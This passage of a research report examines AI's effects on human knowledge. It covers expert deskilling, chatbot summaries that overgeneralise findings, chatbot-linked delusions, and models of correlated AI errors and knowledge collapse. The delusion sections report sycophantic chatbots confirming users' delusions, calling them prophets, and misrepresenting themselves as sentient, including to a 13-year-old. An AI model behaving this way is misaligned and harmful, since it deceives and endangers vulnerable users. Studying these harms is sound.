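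The benefits also vary between studies, so a result for one group of doctors is weak evidence about another. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, used the same brand of AI system and the same threshold of 1,000 colonoscopies, but found the opposite pattern. Experts' detection rate was 59.9% with AI and 47.3% without it, while less experienced doctors did not improve significantly.

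There is even less evidence on people who learn the procedure with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six people. Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds something. Other professions have hardly any comparable measurements.

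### One sentence, different beliefs

Experts and laypeople can believe different things after reading the same sentence. Scientists often describe their results with generics, which are statements about a whole category without words such as "some" or "most". For example, "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" doesn't specify whether statins do this for everyone, for most people or only for patients like those in the trial.

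In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. They also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how far ratings of generic statements differed from laypeople's.

| Who or what rated the statements | How widely they apply | How credible they are |
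|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in these two fields rated the claims as applying less widely than laypeople did, and the models rated them as applying more widely than either group did. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were only 20 of these scientists. Peters and colleagues think that knowing a field's problems, such as findings that other researchers could not reproduce, makes people more cautious about its claims.

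A misunderstanding can therefore grow in stages. A researcher writes that a treatment works, meaning that it worked on average for middle-aged patients in one trial. A chatbot summarizes the paper and keeps the broad wording or makes it broader. A cardiologist who reads the summary wonders who took part in the trial, while an 80-year-old patient concludes that the treatment will work for her.

People read a claim more narrowly when it is in the past tense ("statins reduced the risk" rather than "statins reduce the risk"), but this rewording helped laypeople much less than psychologists. Asked how best to report a result, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the generic version, a present-tense claim with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time, partly because it was easier for non-experts to understand.

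The study did not test what people believe after reading a chatbot's summary. A model's high rating of a claim may sometimes be justified, because the model draws on other research. The gap between experts and the public could be larger than these figures suggest, since about 93% of the "laypeople" had a bachelor's degree. All the participants came from Western countries.

### What AI does to expert communities

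A scientific community's knowledge depends on both how many ideas its members have and how well they test each other's ideas. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

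Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. Each scientist may then be more productive, while the field gains ideas faster than reliable findings. A longer backlog of untested ideas can be useful, since researchers with more hypotheses can choose better ones to test. But it becomes a problem if people outside the field, or AI systems that learn from its papers, mistake untested ideas for established results. The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, which may be as unreliable as the software developers' were.

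Mathematicians can often check an AI's work with near certainty, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. This makes automation bias much less of a problem, but understanding the mathematics is still a problem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

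A mathematician who proves a theorem usually learns why it is true and develops methods that others can use. If an AI system finds the proof, the community gains a true belief but may not gain that understanding. Mathematicians can study the proof afterwards, and a good one could teach them a great deal. They may have less reason to do so, though, if the credit goes to whoever solves the problem first. Students could also lose the practice they would have got from easier unsolved problems, and with it some of the skill needed to understand the next proof. (A later section covers a formal model of how such losses could make a community's shared knowledge collapse.)

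## Who is at risk of serious harm to their grip on reality?

Some people have developed or deepened delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite strong evidence against them) during long conversations with chatbots. Such cases are a tiny share of all use, but chatbots have so many users that the total could still be large. Researchers suspect that people prone to psychosis, isolated people and very heavy users are most at risk. They don't yet know how much a chatbot adds to the risk these people already face.

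### Why averages hide rare harm

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot. The accuracy of 999 people's beliefs rises by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The other person becomes convinced that intelligence agents are following him, and his accuracy falls by 60 points. The average still rises by 0.04 points. Splitting the results by age or education would do little to reveal the harm, because he would be one person among hundreds in each group.

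An experiment may also miss susceptible people entirely. If one person in 1,000 is susceptible, a study of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none. The much larger British persuasion experiments probably included dozens, but their conversations lasted only minutes, while some of the conversations that worry doctors went on for months.

### How agreement can feed a false belief

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its user, who may count each agreement as new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how quickly this can add up:

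**new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)**

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 4. He assumes the chatbot would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 40% of the time if he were wrong, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees. After five agreements the odds are 8 to 1, and he is 89% sure. But if the chatbot agrees as often with false suspicions as with true ones, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still think the chance is 20%.

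Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic only partly protects users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly, and some of them still spiralled into false beliefs. Those who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled less often. The paper also argues that stopping chatbots from making things up would not solve the problem, because a chatbot can still mislead by mentioning only the true facts that suit the user's theory. The result shows that a spiral doesn't require illness or poor reasoning, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real people fall into one.

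Experiments with real people have found milder effects. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Those who used a popular chatbot with its default behaviour became more confident but got no closer to the right rule, much as people did when they were given only evidence that fitted their guess.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, tested how sycophantic AI affects real conflicts between people. After a live chat with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again, which could expose them to more flattery.

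These experiments are good evidence that sycophancy causes overconfidence, but they did not test whether it causes delusions. They also provide little evidence about who is most susceptible. Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and people who liked AI trusted the model more. But their published analysis of these traits estimates one effect of sycophancy for all participants, so it can't show whether sycophancy affected some people more than others.

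### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harmful patterns in real use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic. Claude models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a validation test, over 95% of the main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

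The study measured reality distortion potential, which is a conversation's potential to lead the user to form distorted beliefs. A conversation was rated mild if the AI failed to correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it supplied fabricated information or confirmed a delusional belief, such as that the government was plotting against the user. A severe rating is therefore not a diagnosis, and some severe cases may involve no delusion.

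About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as an acute crisis or a threat to their safety.

Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often it endorsed something the user already suspected, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer. In one group of conversations, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" as users described technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. In another, it told users that they were prophets or divine beings. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's grip on reality escalated as users built on each confirmation, and few users tested their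 beliefs against reality.

Risk depended heavily on the topic. Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Together, moderate or severe cases of the three problems occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% each of those about health and about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot about their divorce could therefore face a much higher risk than someone who uses it equally often for programming.

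The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI and dependence on it. This is a correlation, and people in crisis bring different problems to a chatbot than people who are well. The same Claude model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm, using the same transcript. A frightened message about being followed could raise both ratings, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

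### Potential and actual harm

A conversation that could distort a user's beliefs may not change them. The user might be writing a story, might doubt the answer, or might ask a friend about it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", or had acted on one. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

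The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. But a transcript can't show what the user would have believed without AI. Someone who was already sure of a conspiracy might have ended the same relationship after reading a web forum.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. People may be pleased to have a suspicion confirmed, and they can't mark down a conversation for an error they haven't noticed. But ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, probably because many regretted it. One person wrote "it wasn't me" about an AI-drafted message they had sent.

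These ratings matter because developers use human feedback to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used in this training on 360 invented prompts designed to draw harmful replies from an AI. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the share of harmful ones much. Standard training may therefore not remove the problem, even if it doesn't make it much worse.

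### Did the problem grow during 2025?

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before can't fully explain the rise, because it continued over several months.

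A change in topics can't explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Signs of user vulnerability increased too. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate conversations. Better models could also produce an apparent rise, because if users have fewer ordinary failures to complain about, troubling conversations make up more of the rated sample. The data can't separate these explanations, and the trend among users who never rate anything may be different.

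### How many people could this affect?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy. It also estimates that about 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

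The table converts the shares into numbers per 100 million.

| What the company's data showed | Unit | Share | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential (Claude) | Conversations | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of an adopted false belief (Claude) | Conversations | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability (Claude) | Conversations | About 0.33% | About 330,000 |
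| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Even a rate of one in a thousand, slightly above the rate of severe reality distortion potential, would mean 100,000 conversations in every 100 million. Those conversations could come from 100,000 people having one each, or 10,000 people having ten each. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not link conversations from the same user. OpenAI counted people instead, and its rate implies 560,000 people a week among about 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

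All these figures are sensitive to small errors because the events are so rare. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis. If the detection software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 of the other users, about half the people it flags will be well. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch most real cases.

OpenAI's estimate also doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population have psychosis, and many of them use chatbots. To show that ChatGPT adds to the total, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have become ill without it.

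### What case reports can show

Doctors have begun to publish detailed cases. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that it is not a formal diagnosis. The review describes a typical course in which someone first uses a chatbot for practical tasks, moves on to personal questions, and then becomes steadily more detached from reality as the chatbot agrees with them.

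*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs or another substance, so the chatbot was at most a contributing cause.

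*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the timing is clearer. A 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, but he had improved little after six weeks. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis came before this heavy use, so the chatbot may have hindered his recovery but is unlikely to have started the illness.

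A case report can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, and sometimes what happened first, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. Case reports also can't show how common such cases are, because doctors don't write reports about users who stay well.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

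*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used what appear to be largely the same logs to test whether users and chatbots influenced each other. A statistical model that let the chatbot's messages affect the user's later ones fitted the data much better than one without this influence. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but something else, such as several nights without sleep, could have made the user's messages more extreme. The sample included only people who reported harm, so it can't show how they differed from heavy users who weren't harmed.

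### Prior illness, isolation and heavy use

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that delusions develop when a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. They call this mechanism provisional, but it would explain why most heavy users don't become deluded and why people with similar vulnerabilities might have different outcomes with different chatbots.

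Evidence on each risk factor is thin. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* collects reports that describe people who are prone to psychosis or socially isolated as likely to be vulnerable. However, some of its numbered "cases" are commentaries or literature reviews rather than patients. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) says the risks of AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) seem to be concentrated among heavy users, many of whom are isolated. Some users had withdrawal-like symptoms when a companion service shut down.

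Isolation and heavy chatbot use could be results of illness as well as causes. Someone who is becoming psychotic may avoid friends and sleep badly, which leaves more hours for a chatbot. The chatbot's agreement could then make the illness worse. A survey at a single point in time would find heavy use and delusions together whether the use was a cause of the delusions, a consequence or both.

Researchers can't ethically give people with psychosis a more sycophantic chatbot to test whether it harms them. But when a developer has a less sycophantic model ready, it could release the model to randomly chosen users first. If fewer of them than of the other users later showed signs of delusion, that would be good evidence that the more sycophantic model contributed to delusions. Such a trial would need a very large number of users, and ideally their consent to link their chat and medical records.

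### Children and adolescents

Children in Britain are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who went online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 81% as the rate for ages 11 to 17 and 64% as the rate for adults.

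Among the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or to have someone to talk to. If the 81% covers the whole age range, roughly one in 14 children online used a chatbot for this second purpose. The survey did not establish whether any of them came to harm.

Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, at the same time. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks that go beyond single harmful messages. A child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with a friend may come to rely on its version of events, even though no single reply would break a rule. Filters that block particular words or topics would not detect this.

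Other surveys suggest that vulnerable children use chatbots for company more than other children do. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) reports this pattern in Britain, but its definition of "vulnerable" includes any child who receives support for special educational needs, so it provides little evidence about children at risk of psychosis. According to DIGIT, earlier Ofcom research found that few children questioned the accuracy of AI. Young adults may be warier. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), two in five people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted such companions "completely" or "quite a bit".

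These surveys measured use and attitudes, not whether children's beliefs became less accurate. The most direct evidence of harm here is a single case, described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026). A 13-year-old girl's parents took her to hospital with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and total insomnia. They had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, cold symptoms and confusion, and her doctors tested extensively for a physical illness. The chatbot clearly gave her false information, but the messages alone can't show that it caused her psychosis.

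### Can chatbots calm or correct vulnerable people?

Chatbots can challenge delusions as well as encourage them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that no aircraft or outside force can do this, acknowledges that he is frightened, suggests ways to calm down, and encourages him to contact a doctor or someone he trusts.

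OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 made such replies much more common. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians also judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other on what a good reply was only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests scored the model's replies and didn't measure what users believed afterwards.

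The best evidence that a chatbot can correct people comes from experiments that measured belief in conspiracy theories and found that AI reduced it. But the researchers had told those models to argue against the theory. Someone with a delusion chooses what to ask and can switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Some Claude users treated matching answers from other AI systems as further proof that they had a cosmic identity.

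Evidence that chatbots improve wellbeing is also mixed. Some users of AI companions report less loneliness and better moods, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men. But Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained use that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological or social health.

A chatbot's effect on a vulnerable person may depend on who else they can talk to. Among Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on AI, about a quarter involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. If one of these users has a delusion, there may be nobody but the chatbot to challenge it, so the delusion may go uncorrected if the chatbot agrees.

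## How do uneven effects on individuals add up in a community or a country?

A community's shared beliefs can become less accurate even when AI makes each member more accurate, because errors that people take from the same system don't cancel out. Formal models suggest that AI can also change whose evidence counts and discourage people from learning things that others rely on. There is little field evidence yet for any of these effects.

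### Why a crowd can get worse as its members get better

When 1,000 people estimate a number, some aim too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancel out in the average. Shared errors don't. If any two people's errors have the same correlation, r, then n people's judgements are worth fewer independent ones:

**number of independent judgements = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

At a correlation of r = 0.1, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 10 independent people. Adding a million more would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 10 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached the same general conclusion.

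People who consult the same AI system adopt some of its errors. In the invented example below, each person's own estimate is typically off by 10 points, as is the AI system's answer, and all of these errors are unrelated. Each person then combines their own estimate with the AI's answer.

| Weight on the AI's answer | Correlation between people's errors | One person's typical error | Typical error of the average of 1,000 people |
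|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

In this example, AI makes every individual more accurate but makes the average of their judgements less accurate, and the group that relies on AI most has the least accurate average. This matters most where a society pools many people's judgements, as in elections and markets.

The example exaggerates the harm because real people's errors are correlated even without AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If it were 0.2 in the example, the crowd's error would be 4.5 points without AI, 4.2 with a quarter of the weight on AI, and 5.5 with half. A community whose members already make the same mistakes can gain from moderate use of AI, because it adds a source with different errors. The gain would be smaller if the AI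 had learned those mistakes from the community's writing.

AI can also make people's errors more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a score for shared errors was 47.1 among people without AI and 25.7 among people who had AI help only during the task. Pooling people's diagnoses also improved accuracy more in the group with help. The AI probably corrected mistakes that many people were making, so the remaining errors were more varied. However, this AI was a predictive system rather than a chatbot.

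### Does it help to ask several AI systems?

When three chatbots give a user the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make similar errors. Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so by the formula the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

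*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. But Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings.

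The pattern is similar for legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

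Choosing models from different developers only sometimes reduces the errors they share. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the models did better as a panel than any of them did alone. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that on one of its two main tests, models from the same family shared no more errors than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, so future models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

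Disagreement between good advisers is normal. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent on about 61% of questions, even though the majority would almost always be right. If 20 chatbots nearly always agree, the questions may be easy or the chatbots may share their errors. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related evidence as independent, so users may become too confident when several chatbots agree.

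### Adding an AI system to a social network

Shared errors are only part of the problem, because people also learn from each other, and AI systems learn from people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this process, starting with a standard model of social learning that DeGroot introduced in 1974. Each person starts with a private estimate of an unknown number. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. If everyone is connected, at least indirectly, they eventually agree on one number, called the consensus.

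The researchers then add an AI system that learns from everyone's current beliefs. Its training weights are the shares that different groups contribute to what it learns. A group that writes more online might have a larger weight. In each round, the system's answer changes as follows:

**AI's new answer = ρ × its previous answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs**

The number ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of updating. At a low ρ, the system quickly follows current beliefs, and at a high ρ it mostly keeps its old answer. People then take account of the AI's answer:

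**person's new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people they listen to + β × AI's answer**

Here β (beta) is the person's reliance on AI. Together, the two formulas create a feedback loop.

Everyone's private evidence is equally good in this model, so the best possible answer is the plain average of all the initial estimates. The learning gap is the distance between that answer and the consensus. AI improves learning if it makes this gap smaller.

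### An illustration with two groups

This example applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. In a country, 80% of people belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. Two people in the same group are four times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups. This is a form of homophily, people's tendency to listen mostly to others in their own group. Everyone's reliance on AI is 0.3, and ρ is 0.5.

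People want to know how many days a year a river floods. The majority's initial estimates average 10 and the minority's average 20, so the best answer is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.

| Case | Minority's share of training weight | Minority's share of influence on the consensus | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 10.5% | 11.05 | 0.95 |
| Training weights match the population | 20% | 15.2% | 11.52 | 0.48 |
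| Minority underrepresented | 5% | 7.8% | 10.78 | 1.22 |
| Groups weighted equally | 50% | 30.1% | 13.01 | 1.01 |

Without AI, the minority's evidence has about half the influence it should have. Majority members give only 6% of their attention to the minority, because it is small and they have few links to it, while minority members give half of theirs to the majority. An AI system that represents both groups fairly halves the learning gap, because it brings the minority's evidence to people who would otherwise rarely hear it. If the minority supplies only 5% of the training weight, perhaps because there is little text in its language, the gap is more than a quarter larger than without AI.

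In each of these cases everyone ends up believing the same number, so a survey of final beliefs would show no difference between the groups. To see that one group's evidence had counted for too little, researchers would need to know what people believed at the start.

### Why fast updating is risky

In the model, the minority also has more influence when the AI system updates more slowly (a higher ρ). With training weights that match the population, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the minority's influence from 15.2% to 18.1%, while lowering it to 0.1 reduces that influence to 14.3%. The system's first answer comes from people's original estimates. A slow system keeps much of that answer, whereas a fast one soon replaces it with beliefs that the majority's conversations have already shaped.

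Slow updating preserves bad training weights as well as good ones. If the minority supplies only 5% of the training weight, its influence is 6.1% with slow updating and 8.4% with fast updating. In practice, a slow system might keep learning mainly from text written before chatbots became common. This would help only if that text represented both groups well.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general result about how quickly the AI is updated. Because a developer doesn't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI, they ask whether any fixed training weights would improve learning across a range of societies. They find that a range of such weights exists if updating is slower than a certain threshold, but essentially none exist if it is faster.

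This test is demanding because the weights must work for every combination of the two groups' reliance on AI, from almost none to almost total. A fast system could fail it and still improve learning in most real societies. The theorem also assumes strong segregation. For groups of 80% and 20%, links within a group must be more than 8 times as likely as links between groups in every society considered, and more than 80 times as likely in the most segregated one. The researchers say these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the illustration, where the ratio is four.

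### How extra weight for a minority can backfire

A developer who knows that a minority has too little influence might give it more weight in training. In the illustration, the minority's ideal share of the training weight is about 30%, which would bring the consensus to exactly 12. Any share from about 11% to 49% is better than having no AI. Equal weighting gives the minority, a fifth of the population, almost a third of the influence, and the consensus overshoots to 13.01.

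The right correction depends on how much the groups already talk to each other. When the minority supplies 45% of the training weight, AI reduces the learning gap from 0.95 to 0.76 if links within groups are four times as likely as links between them. If they are only twice as likely, AI increases the gap from 0.57 to 0.73, because people in the less segregated society already hear more from the minority and need less correction.

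Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that give the minority more than half of the training weight, provided people's reliance on AI is equal and fairly low. Such systems help only at intermediate levels of segregation. They overcorrect if the groups mix freely. If the groups hardly mix, they talk to each other too little to offset the weight the AI gives to the minority.

Giving the majority too much weight in training never improves learning. If the two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population and rely equally on AI, learning always gets worse when the majority supplies more than about 94% of the training weight, and more segregation widens the gap. A minority language could easily make up less than 6% of a model's training data. The case for some correction is therefore stronger than the case for equal weighting.

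### One system for everyone or several local ones?

A community may know much more about some subjects than others. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to two topics and two groups, where each group has first-hand evidence on only one topic. For example, a fishing port might know about fish stocks and a mining town about mine safety. They compare a single global AI system with two local ones, each trained only on what the informed group believes about its own topic.

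Local systems improve learning on both topics, as long as each group relies more on its own system than the other group does. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system uses the same training weights for both. If the port has 70% of the influence on every consensus, the network loses 30% of the useful evidence about fish and 70% of the useful evidence about mines. The two losses add up to 100% whatever the weights. With local systems they add up to less, so the global system must lose more on at least one topic.

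The result depends heavily on assuming that a global system can't change its weights from one topic to another, but a language model can learn to rely on fishery surveys for one question and mining reports for another. The comparison also assumes that somebody has correctly identified the informed group. On contested subjects, such as the causes of crime, each group may think it is the informed one. The theorem is therefore a good reason to preserve local sources of knowledge, but a weaker reason to build a separate chatbot for every community.

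### What the network model leaves out

Each person in the model gets only one piece of evidence, at the start. In reality, people can get new evidence, since the river floods again the following year and anyone can count the days. That would give them a chance to correct a distorted consensus. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes related models in which people learn from their own new evidence as well as from their neighbours, and can successfully pool what they know under certain conditions.

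In the model, the AI system has no outside evidence either, since it learns only from people's beliefs. A chatbot that could look up river gauge records might correct both groups at once. The model fits best when evidence is scarce, scattered and slow to arrive, as with early reports of a drug's rare side effects, and less well when anyone can check the answer.

The averaging rule also guarantees eventual consensus, because everyone gives some weight to everyone else, at least indirectly. But real disagreements about religion or abortion can last for generations, and the model can't show whether AI would deepen them. People's reliance on AI is also fixed in the model, so they never learn to distrust a system that misleads them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest adding several competing global systems to the model and letting people choose how much to rely on each.

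### How general knowledge could collapse

People in the network model share what they already know. They may also choose how much effort to put into learning more, and good AI advice can make that effort seem less worthwhile. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this choice.

In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who investigates a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor benefits mainly from helping this patient, while the added medical knowledge mostly benefits others.

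An AI system that gives accurate advice about each patient reduces the doctor's reason to investigate. The patient may do just as well, or better. But if every doctor investigates less, the profession learns less, and its existing knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. The stock of general knowledge follows this formula:

**1 ÷ next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (current knowledge + new knowledge from effort) + change in the world**

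The stock of knowledge is measured as precision, so a higher number means a smaller typical error. Suppose the stock is 4, effort adds 1 in each period, and change in the world is 0.05. Effort raises the stock to 5, and change in the world then lowers it to 1 ÷ (1/5 + 0.05) = 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves what effort adds and nothing else changes, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9.

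The decline in knowledge may continue, because people learn less from their efforts when general knowledge is lower. A doctor who understands less about disease, for example, also learns less from examining a patient. As knowledge falls, people make even less effort, which reduces knowledge further.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, AI lowers the community's general knowledge, but that knowledge settles above zero. If effort falls by more than 4%, general knowledge recovers only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise slides towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond some level of accuracy, knowledge collapses however much the community starts with.

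A response above 4% is very strong, because a 10% fall in the reward would then reduce effort by more than a third. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly people respond. Medicine may be safer than many fields, because doctors must study for years to qualify, whether or not they would choose to.

Better sharing of human knowledge makes collapse less likely in the model, because each person's effort helps more people. Some communities could therefore be at greater risk than others. The model divides society into "islands" whose members share knowledge only with each other. All the islands are the same size, but the equations would also work for islands of different sizes, and a smaller island would collapse at a lower level of AI accuracy. A profession that works in a language with few speakers might therefore be more vulnerable than one that works in English, unless its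 members also read English.

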